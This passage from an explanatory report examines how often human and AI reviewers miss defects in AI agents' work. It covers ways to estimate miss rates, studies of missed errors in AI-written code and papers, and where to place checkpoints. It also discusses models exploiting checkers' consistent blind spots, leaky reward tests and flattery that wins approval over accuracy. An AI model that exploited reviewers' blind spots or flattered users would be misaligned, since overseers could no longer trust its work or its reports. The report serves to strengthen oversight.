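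Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. In a separate test where a simulated user pressed the model to change its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. People rated the more accurate version as less satisfying and less respectful. But they did not prefer versions told to agree with them over the ordinary one, so more flattery may not keep raising approval. The study involved no training, so it shows only which behavior would be rated higher.

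Studies of automated checkers help explain when training makes errors harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to produce outputs that trigger the errors. With random errors, the training signal is proportional to d − a, and the errors mostly just slow learning. Consistent errors can do much more damage, because the same wrong output earns a reward every time. In one study Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker's d fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it judged became stronger.

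A consistent blind spot doesn't always lead to more errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write code, using either a weak set of tests that always accepted certain wrong programs or a much more thorough set. In the main comparison, the weak tests inflated the models' apparent success by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. About half of the suspect programs that the weak tests rewarded were wrong, but the models already made these mistakes before training, and the mistakes didn't become more common during it. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

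Occasional detection may also be enough to stop a model from learning an error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that always accepted a particular wrong output ruined training. When the checker accepted that output only half the time, training no longer favored it and was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. If human approval works similarly, raising d from 0 to 0.5 for a reviewer's worst blind spot could help more than the same increase elsewhere.

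Reviewers can also delay judgment until they know how the work turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), a model trained on feedback that accounted for simulated later outcomes did better on tests of hallucination and sycophancy than one trained on immediate feedback. A company could similarly judge a change by whether it still works a month later, but this would miss defects that stay hidden longer.

None of these later studies measured how often people miss errors before and after a current model's training, so the size of the effect on today's reviewers is uncertain. A company that never trains a model can still cause a similar problem when it chooses between agents. Suppose 2% of one agent's changes have defects and the reviewer finds 60% of them, while 3% of another agent's changes have defects and she finds 30%. Ignoring false alarms, she flags 12 of the first agent's changes per 1,000 and 9 of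 the second's. If the company picks the second agent because it has fewer flags, 21 defects per 1,000 changes will escape instead of 8.

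## How to estimate a miss rate

A reviewer can't record the defects she misses, so a company can't calculate her miss rate from her reviews alone. If she finds 12 real defects in a month's 1,000 changes, the changes may have contained 12, 20 or 60 defects, which would make her miss rate 0%, 40% or 80%. To estimate how many she missed, the company can plant defects, have a second person review the same work, compare the records of many reviewers, or wait for missed defects to cause failures. All four methods tend to underestimate the miss rate.

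### Planting known defects

In seeding, somebody puts known defects into the work, the reviewer examines it without knowing where they are, and the company counts how many she finds, then removes them all before release. If she finds s of the S seeded defects,

d = s / S

If she also finds n real defects in the same work, the estimated number of real defects is n/d. For example, if she finds 30 of 50 seeded defects and 12 real ones, d is 0.6 and there were about 20 real defects, so she missed about 8.

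*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Mills with proposing this method for software testing in 1972. The result holds for real defects only if the seeded ones are equally hard to find, and Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that seeded defects are usually much easier to find. If the reviewer finds 80% of the seeded defects but only 60% of the real ones (12 of 20), the company will conclude that there were 15 real defects and that she missed 3.

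One remedy is to seed with real defects. Briand and colleagues used data from two earlier experiments, in which the experimenters had put real mistakes from development back into the documents. A company could similarly reuse defective changes from its AI agent's history. Even these defects may be too easy to catch, because somebody eventually found all of them.

Too many seeds can also distort the result. Adding 50 defective changes to a month's usual 1,000 raises the defect rate from 2% to nearly 7%, which could raise her d by weakening the low-prevalence effect. Adding ten a month for five months would keep the rate at about 3%.

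### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works for defects if two reviewers examine the same work separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ n₂ / m

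Suppose two reviewers find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 defects, which suggests that her d is 0.6 and that her 12 defects are 60% of a total of 20. Together they found 16, so by this estimate both missed 4. The estimate is rough when numbers are this small. With 5 defects in common, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

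Someone must first remove false alarms from both lists and decide when two differently worded comments describe the same defect. If each list also contained five unrecognized false alarms, with none appearing on both, the estimate would rise from 20 to more than 42.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If some defects are hard for both reviewers to find, they will have more findings in common and the estimated number of defects will be too low. In the earlier example, the reviewer could not recognize 5 of the 20 defects and found each of the others with probability 0.8. Two such reviewers would each find 12 defects on average, 9.6 of them in common, which gives an estimate of 15 defects. The company would believe they had missed fewer than one defect between them, when they had missed between five and six. It would also estimate d at 0.8 instead of 0.6.

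Using reviewers who work differently reduces this bias. With the average miss rates from the railway signalling experiment, the formula would underestimate the total by about 16% for two code readers and 21% for two testers. For one code reader and one tester, it would overestimate the total by about 6%, because each found faults that the other tended to miss.

Basin applied the method to pairs of software testers in 1973, and it came into use for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand and colleagues tested several versions with data from NASA software professionals, who had inspected eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Each document had six to eight inspectors. The researchers formed every possible smaller team from each group and compared the estimate from each team's results with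 the true number of defects.

The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was satisfactory. The best one for three inspectors, the jackknife estimator, had a median error of −27%. Some other versions were closer on average but occasionally gave several times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife with at least four inspectors, though its estimates still varied considerably. In its simplest form, for k reviewers, it is

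N = D + f₁ (k − 1) / k

Here D is the number of different defects found, and f₁ is the number that only one reviewer found. If f₁ is high, there are probably other defects that no reviewer found. In the blind-spot example, the formula gives about 17 defects for two reviewers, which is better than 15 but still too low. No formula of this kind can count defects that no reviewer can see.

### Modeling violations and detection together

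Many organizations review each item only once but use many reviewers. If the reviewers get similar work and some find far more defects than others, those who find fewer are probably missing some. Feinstein (1990) turned this idea into a general statistical method in *Detection Controlled Estimation*.

The method uses two equations. One gives the probability pᵢ that item i contains a violation, based on features of the item. The other gives the probability dⱼ that reviewer j detects a violation that is there. A review then produces a finding with probability pᵢ dⱼ. It produces none with probability

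(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ (1 − dⱼ)

because either there was no violation or the reviewer missed it. A computer searches for the values that make the actual pattern of findings most likely.

Suppose three reviewers receive changes at random and find real defects in 1.8%, 1.2% and 0.6% of them. Their detection probabilities must be roughly in the ratio 3:2:1. But the records fit a 2% defect rate, with the reviewers finding 90%, 60% and 30% of defects, just as well as a 4% defect rate, with the reviewers finding 45%, 30% and 15%.

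So the method is much better at comparing reviewers than at measuring any one of them. Feinstein acknowledges that his absolute figures depend on the assumed form of the equations, which in effect gives the highest detection rates to the best examiners in the data. Those rates ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. If the best examiners actually detect less than that, the estimates are too high for everyone. One way to pin down the absolute rates is to test an outstanding examiner on a set of reference cases. A company could similarly plant known defects in the work its best reviewer checks, then use the ratios between reviewers to estimate d for the others.

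Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the method to US audits of 5,317 tax returns for 1982 and 1985, allowing for examiners who find only part of the evasion on a return. The average examiner found about half of the evaded income, and examiners differed widely. The estimate of total evasion by people who filed returns was within 2% of the tax agency's own, which came mostly from a 1976 study in which examiners with extra information rechecked returns. This agreement is good evidence for the overall level, but the details are less convincing. In the model's estimates, overstated deductions were harder to detect than unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail, and Feinstein calls this result somewhat troubling. The model also assumes that examiners never raise false alarms.

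For persistent violations, the model also has to allow for the possibility that a violation found today was already there at the last inspection. Feinstein allowed for this in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), a study of more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He used the model to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

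The IRS has used versions of the method since its estimates for tax year 2001. For 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost each year to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog. Nearly half of the adjusted estimate is therefore tax that no auditor found. GAO criticized the IRS for not analyzing why auditors had missed it, and in 2025 the IRS reported that it was developing a new method.

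A company can use the same approach for code review if it assigns changes at random. If senior reviewers get the riskiest changes, they will find more defects even if they are no better at detecting them. The company also needs plenty of data. If two reviewers with d of 0.6 and 0.3 each review 1,000 changes, they would find about 12 and 6 defects, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

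### Following up failures in use

A company can also wait for missed defects to cause failures, trace each failure to the change that caused it, and look up whether a reviewer passed that change. If reviewers found F defects and L missed ones have since come to light, then

d = F / (F + L/s)

where s is the share of missed defects that have come to light so far. Many companies leave out s, which amounts to assuming that every missed defect has already appeared.

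Suppose the reviewer finds 12 defects and misses 8. If one of the 8 has caused a failure after a month, her d appears to be 92%. If four have done so after six months, it appears to be 75%. The most recent reviews therefore look the best. If older records show that half of missed defects come to light within six months, setting s to 0.5 corrects the six-month estimate to the true 60%. But after six months, the company may have switched to a newer agent that makes different mistakes.

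Some problems take far longer to find. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, reports that many of one year's near-misses at US nuclear plants involved problems that the plants' own tests and inspections had missed for years, sometimes decades. The group proposed that after each near-miss, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ask whether its own routine inspections could and should have found the problem sooner. The answers would also help explain why inspectors miss problems, which a detection probability alone does not.

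Reporting is also incomplete. Users may work around a fault without mentioning it, and engineers may repair it without looking up who reviewed the change. Older records can't correct for defects that nobody reports, so s is usually too high and d comes out too high as well. Reported defects are disproportionately those that cause obvious trouble. This helps if the company mainly wants to know how well reviewers catch such defects, but a defect that quietly corrupts data may never be counted.

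### How many known defects are enough

To estimate d to within a margin e with 95% confidence, a company needs about

1.96² d(1 − d) / e²

known defects. For a d near 0.6, this gives the following numbers. The last column shows how many ordinary changes contain that many defects at a defect rate of 2%.

| Margin | Known defects | Changes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 23 | 1,150 |
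| 10 percentage points | 92 | 4,600 |
| 5 percentage points | 369 | 18,450 |

Somebody has to check all of those changes against a reliable standard to find out which ones are defective. At $20 each, 4,600 checks would cost $92,000. Full review gained $1,060 a month in the earlier example, so recovering that cost would take more than seven years. Having the reviewer read 92 seeded changes would cost only $1,840, plus the work of making the seeds. For most companies, seeding is therefore the only affordable way to measure d directly, despite its bias.

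Existing records can reduce the work somewhat. If the company has already confirmed which of the changes she flagged over a year had real defects, it needs to recheck only a random sample of about 3,100 changes that she passed. Estimating d for one kind of defect takes just as many known defects of that kind. If a missing permission check occurs in one change in 2,000, finding 92 of them would mean checking 184,000 changes.

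A perfect score on a small test still leaves the true error rate uncertain. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, had an AI auditor examine 12 defective and 12 sound packages of code and proofs. It judged all 24 correctly, but the 95% interval for its accuracy on each group runs from 75.8% to 100%, so its false alarm rate could be more than 20%.

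The standard must also raise almost no false alarms. Suppose the checkers find every real defect but wrongly call 0.5% of sound changes defective. In 1,000 changes, they would add about five false defects to the 20 real ones. The reviewer would rightly have passed nearly all of those five, but each one she passed would count as a miss, lowering her estimated d from 60% to 49%.

### Checking AI reviewers against human labels

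A company that uses an AI model to judge other models' work can measure the judge's error rates against human labels, meaning people's verdicts on the same outputs, and then correct the observed defect rate as described earlier. Alternatively, it can use the labeling effort to have people check a random sample of the outputs directly.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared how many labels the two approaches need. Eight models judged one another's answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with text only and one with images. Measuring the judge's error rates took fewer labels than direct checking for only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model on the text questions, and for none on the questions with images. The comparison even favored the judges, since it assumed unlimited free verdicts and ignored the labels needed to find enough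 wrong answers.

An AI judge can have high overall accuracy and still not save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. By the paper's formula, estimating the defect rate with an AI judge that had the same error rates as the reviewer in the running example would take about five times as many labels as direct checking. Most of those labels would be needed to measure the judge's false alarm rate precisely enough.

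Choi and colleagues' main analysis treats human labels as correct, and their experiments used the tests' answer keys in place of people. In an appendix, they show how to correct for human errors if a company knows how often they occur, for example from cases that experts have settled. Without that knowledge, one label per output generally isn't enough to determine the true error rate. A company that treats fallible labels as correct measures only how often the judge agrees with people, so a judge that misses the same defects they do will look better than it is. The correction for the judge also assumes that its errors are independent of human errors, which is doubtful for defects that are hard for both to detect.

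### Choosing a reviewer without measuring d

Sometimes a company only needs to know which reviewer is better. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) examines how many verified answers a company must buy to choose between keeping a model's original answers and using those of one of several AI reviewers. The method skips items on which all the options agree, because a verified answer there wouldn't help choose between them. It stops once the remaining answers can't change the choice by more than a set margin.

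In one study, verifying an average of 223 out of 700 answers was enough to guarantee a choice with at most seven fewer correct answers than the best option. On new questions, the chosen option was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% when Bui and Mai chose the model that was most accurate working alone. In a second study, which used numerical reports, the method did not improve accuracy.

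The first study also shows why a company should test reviewers on reviewing. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly by themselves. When they reviewed another model's answers, Haiku corrected 46% of the wrong ones and GPT-5.4 mini corrected 43%. But Haiku also changed 16% of the right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8% for GPT-5.4 mini, and finished with 51 fewer correct answers.

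Bui and Mai assume that the verified answers are correct, and their guarantee covers only the comparison between the options. In a study of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore, two methods of choosing the figure to publish differed in only five reports, and checking those five was enough to prove that the methods were equally accurate. When Bui and Mai recalculated all 48 figures, they found that each method was right in only eight reports and that both had given the same wrong figure in 35. Similarly, a company that rechecks only the changes on which its reviewers disagree can find the better reviewer with few checks, but it will never find the defects that all of them passed.

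## How many defects people miss in AI work

The running example assumes that the reviewer finds 60% of the defects she looks at. In studies where the experimenters knew which work was defective, people reviewing AI output often did worse. Programmers resolved 39% of the defects that a coding agent's automated checks had not revealed, and another group recognized 49% of wrong AI-written assertions. Researchers who checked a long AI-written paper without AI help found almost none of its planted errors.

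### How much people miss in human work

People also miss many errors in other people's work. The usual error rate in complex visual inspection is 20% to 30%, according to See and colleagues, and inspectors generally miss defects more often than they raise false alarms. The rate can be much higher in difficult conditions. In *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, Leach and Morris (1998) found error rates of 47% for inspection by eye and 24% for a method that uses magnetic particles to reveal cracks.

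Journal reviewers miss more than that. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers, and 418 to 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, so their d was around 0.3. The trial tested whether training would help, but the average stayed low for all three papers.

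Some reviewers miss almost every error. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes a trial in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine planted errors, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none. If every reviewer had the same one-in-three chance of finding each error, only about 14% would have found so few. However, reviewers do more than look for errors, and someone who has already found two fatal flaws may see no reason to look for a third. Reviewers might find more if an editor asked for a complete list.

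### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, to build six small features with a coding agent, each requiring one function. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the automated checks in two others. In the last two, its code had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement.

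Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied with the result. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

They resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), with one result missing. With so few tasks, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way. The rate also varied greatly between defects.

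| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class conflicts | Merges classes that are back to back in the same room | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Keeps the first reading listed for a machine, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed for a member, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
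| Tags | Separates tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

Anyone who tests a charge followed by an equal refund will see that the billing total is wrong. A participant has to think of testing two classes where one ends exactly when the other begins to find the class-conflict defect. If the six defects were equally common, two participants working separately would together miss about 41% of them, compared with 37% if all six were equally hard to find.

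Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Because people used the scale differently, these ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. Asking a reviewer whether she checked a change more or less carefully than usual might therefore be more useful to a company than asking how sure she is.

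Most of the people who missed a defect had done some checking of their own. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
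| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants who tested for risks specific to the task resolved 26 of 40 defects, while the others resolved 2 of 31. Better programmers may be more likely to think of such tests, so telling everyone to write them might not improve results as much. Participants who called themselves advanced resolved 57% of silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediates and 17% for beginners, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

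If noticing a defect counted as finding it, the four misses in the last row would raise d from 39% to 45%.

### Why the rate rose in the second round

Participants did the six tasks in two rounds of three, with one silent defect in each round. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round. Dissanayake and colleagues then showed them how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round, participants resolved 18 of 35 (51%).

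About 91% of participants did some extra checking in each round, but afterward their checks were more relevant, and the share who recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after failing a task that had seemed to go well, suspecting there might be a trap. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

The first-round rate is probably a better guide to reviewers who have no particular reason to be suspicious, and it is less than half of the 60% in the running example. A third of the tasks in the experiment had a silent defect. Reviewers who see one defect in 50 changes might catch a smaller share of them, because people tend to miss more when defects are rare. But one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and a reviewer whose company depends on the code may try harder.

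### Whether more time would help

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include fixing the code and checking the fix, so the difference doesn't show that a longer review would have caught the missed defects. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the highest success rates. Participants spent more time on class conflicts, where they resolved one defect in 12, than on billing, where they resolved nine.

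Participants showed no general improvement after a visible failure, though it might have made them look harder at later tasks. They resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

The order of the tasks seemed to matter, however. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Perhaps one success made them relax, but those 11 tasks came from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues report that, by a simple test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If the six people had resolved one more defect, that figure would be about 14%.

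Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants changed correct code because they thought it was defective, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

### Wrong assertions that look right

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) measures both kinds of error. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a specified condition. Some researchers hope people can review AI-written assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code.

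In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions about short functions, taking about two minutes per assertion. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. Half of the assertions were wrong, with errors the models had made themselves rather than errors planted for the experiment.

They rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was about 0.6, compared with 2.1 for the reviewer in the running example. With their error rates, she would flag about 10 of the 20 defective changes each month and about 255 sound ones.

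The results for single functions show why a miss rate means little without a false alarm rate. On one function, participants rejected the wrong assertion 10% of the time and the correct one 8% of the time. On another, they rejected each about 82% of the time. Their verdicts on both functions had almost nothing to do with whether the assertion was correct, even though they missed the wrong assertion 90% of the time on the first and only about 18% of the time on the second. Kaufman and Murali chose these extreme cases for a follow-up study, and each percentage comes from only about a dozen answers.

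Participants who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. Neither group had to repair anything, so this difference is better evidence that finding errors takes time than the gap in the coding-agent experiment. Still, some of the extra time may have come after participants noticed the error. In the follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud, and they mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had.

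Plain English explanations did not help. People judged assertions less accurately when the explanation left out a requirement than when it was exact, and they were more confident with these incomplete explanations than with none. A reviewer who relies on an agent's summary of its own change could have the same problem.

More skilled programmers did no better in Kaufman and Murali's study, unlike in the coding-agent experiment. Their study had more participants, but the tasks also differed, and their participants couldn't run the code or build a test. Skill may matter more when reviewers can investigate.

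### Errors in a long AI-written paper

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave people a much larger piece of work to review. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that carries out research projects. Eight machine-learning researchers received an AI-written paper about one of its projects, together with the project's code, and each had an hour for the review. Queen and colleagues had planted 36 errors in the paper that misrepresented what the code or the system's logs showed. They had left out errors that were obvious or almost impossible to find in an hour.

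Four reviewers worked from the paper and the code without AI tools. They reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error, so each reviewer found 0.7% of the planted errors on average. The other four could also question an AI audit agent that had access to the project's full records. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors, so each found 3.5 planted errors on average, or about 10%.

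Queen and colleagues say that reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many errors. But this ratio depends on the single error found by the group without AI, and one more would have halved it. The comparison also can't separate the help of the AI from access to the records. The records probably mattered a great deal. In a separate test without people, an AI auditor scored 0.97 out of 1 at picking out falsified claims when it had the records, and only 0.27 when it had just the report. (The score reflects both the share of false claims that the auditor finds and the share of its flags that are correct.)

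The reviewers' low scores partly reflect the time limit. They had an hour to find 36 errors, an average of 100 seconds per error, including the time to read the paper and navigate the code. The results don't show how many errors they would have found in a full day. They also don't give a false alarm rate, because some of the unmatched problems may have been real mistakes.

Some reviewers never look at the part of the work that contains the error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. An AI reviewer found a possible fault in one paper's code that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist who evaluated this finding commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to look for it.

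### Whether people review AI work differently

People might miss more defects in AI work because they trust it too much, or find more because they distrust it. Researchers have tested this by changing only the label on a piece of code.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review four short pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The engineers gave similar ratings and left about as many comments whether or not a label said the author had used AI. They rated the same code lower when the label said the author was junior. The paper doesn't report what share of the bugs the engineers found, but some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review.

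In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at these passages for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. But they read no more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. Some of the extra time may have gone to the prompt printed in the label, which 14 participants used in their reviews. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the participants found.

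Neither experiment suggests that people read code less carefully because of an AI label. But the labels described AI as a tool or as the source of a few passages, so the results may not apply when an agent submits dozens of complete changes a day.

AI-written changes get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI, and below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on AI-assisted pull requests and by 54% on the others.

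The falling share of pull requests that get any review directly shows that coverage, f, has dropped. The drop in comments is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be missing more defects, the code may have fewer defects per line, or automated reviewers may be handling problems before people see them.

### Why known failures don't give a miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, a company has to divide the number of defects reviewers missed by the number they had a chance to find, but records of failures usually include only the number missed.

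*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Kononenko and colleagues that in 54% of code reviews at Mozilla, reviewers missed bugs in changes they approved. This is a share of reviews, not of bugs, so it isn't a miss rate. In 1,000 reviews, 540 would have let a buggy change through. Reviewers would have missed 54% of the buggy changes if they had caught a bug in each of the other 460 changes, and all of them if none of those 460 had contained a bug.

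Tracing bugs to the changes that caused them has a similar limitation. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) uses this method to compare merged pull requests from agents and people. The paper suggests two explanations for a decline in bugs over time: reviewers have learned the weaknesses of AI code, and the agents have improved. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because the escape rate falls if either p falls or d rises.

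An invented citation that gets past a lawyer or a peer reviewer is clearly a missed defect, but there is usually no record of the invented citations that someone removed before the document went out. Ten invented citations in published papers could be 10 out of 11 or 10 out of 10,000. Mitchell and colleagues mention research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. That finding is a reason to expect reviewers to miss invented citations, but it doesn't show how often they do.

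The rate at which a user approves an agent's permission requests also doesn't show how carefully she reads them. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful and she approves 95% of all requests. She might be refusing every harmful request and about 3% of the harmless ones, or she might be refusing 5% at random without reading them, and so approving 95% of the harmful ones. To tell which, somebody would have to plant harmful requests or check a sample of her decisions against a reliable standard.

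A clean record can also mislead when nobody knows d. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on scientific problems for several weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many they missed.

### The measured rates compared

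This table compares the experiments in which people reviewed AI output and the researchers knew which parts were wrong. It includes the programming task from Wen and colleagues' experiment on training with human feedback.

| Study | Reviewers | Defects | Time | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | Small models' own programming errors | 10 minutes per program | 70% before training, 52% after |
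| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Older GPT models' own errors in assertions | About 2 minutes each | 49% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Planted defects that passed automated checks | Own choice, about 8 minutes per task | 39% |
| Queen and colleagues, with audit agent | 4 researchers | 36 planted errors in a paper | 1 hour in total | 10% |
| Queen and colleagues, without AI | 4 researchers | The same 36 errors | 1 hour in total | 0.7% |

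For short pieces of code, d was between about 0.4 and 0.7, or as low as 0.28 if we count only the first round of the coding-agent experiment. The running example's 0.6 is plausible but somewhat optimistic. If d were 0.39, each $20 review would prevent only about $16 in losses, and reviewing would pay off only if an escaped defect cost more than about $2,540. When a reviewer has only an hour for a long document with scattered errors, d can be close to zero.

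A company shouldn't simply adopt one of these figures as its own reviewers' d. In the coding-agent experiment, the success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, a wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. A company may therefore learn more about its d from the kinds of defect its agent tends to produce than from how experienced its reviewers are.

These experiments can't show whether AI-made defects are harder to find than human ones, because none of them had the same people look for both in comparable work. The detection rates overlap with those for human work, where journal reviewers found about 30% of planted errors and the students who read railway signalling code found 57%. Researchers chose which errors to plant in two of the four experiments, and the models that made the errors in the other two are now out of date.

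Tests remove many of the visible defects from an agent's work before a person looks at it. Careful human programmers also run tests, so the defects left in their work may be just as hard to find.

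## Placing human checkpoints in an AI agent's task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. A company can add checkpoints where a person examines the work before the agent continues. An early checkpoint can keep the agent from building on a mistake. Whether it also lets fewer mistakes through depends on what the person looks at and how many mistakes she misses.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct and redo

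Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

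Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to calculate where checks should go. In their model, one error spoils every later step. Suppose the user has verified the first i steps and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to a correct result is

W(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) W\*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) [diagnosis + correction + redo + W\*(m − 1)]

W\*(i) is the shortest expected time from step i, given the best choice of step j for the next check. If steps i + 1 to j are all correct, the user continues from j. If the first error is at step m, she inspects each step from i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. She then continues from step m − 1, because the agent may make mistakes in the redone steps. A computer finds the best schedule by working backward from the end of the task, where there is always a check.

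In one simulated task with 16 steps, a check takes 10 seconds, and each step takes 3 seconds to diagnose and 10 to redo. If the agent gets each step right 91% of the time, there is a 53% chance of an error in the first eight steps. When that happens, a check at the halfway point saves the agent from redoing the last eight steps, which would take 80 seconds. The check also shortens the search for errors in the second half. The two savings average roughly 48 seconds. At 99% accuracy they average only about 8 seconds, less than the 10 seconds the check takes.

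In the simulation, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower. The number of checks falls quickly once accuracy passes 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of work that people share with AI, has a similar result. Stopping to check the AI's output at a middle step is never worthwhile if the check is expensive enough compared with doing the next step separately.

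Even when an AI agent completes each step with 99% accuracy, 15% of 16-step tasks contain an error. If a person checks the work only once, at the end, and misses the errors in 40% of those tasks, 6% of all tasks end with an unnoticed error.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with only a final check. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it.

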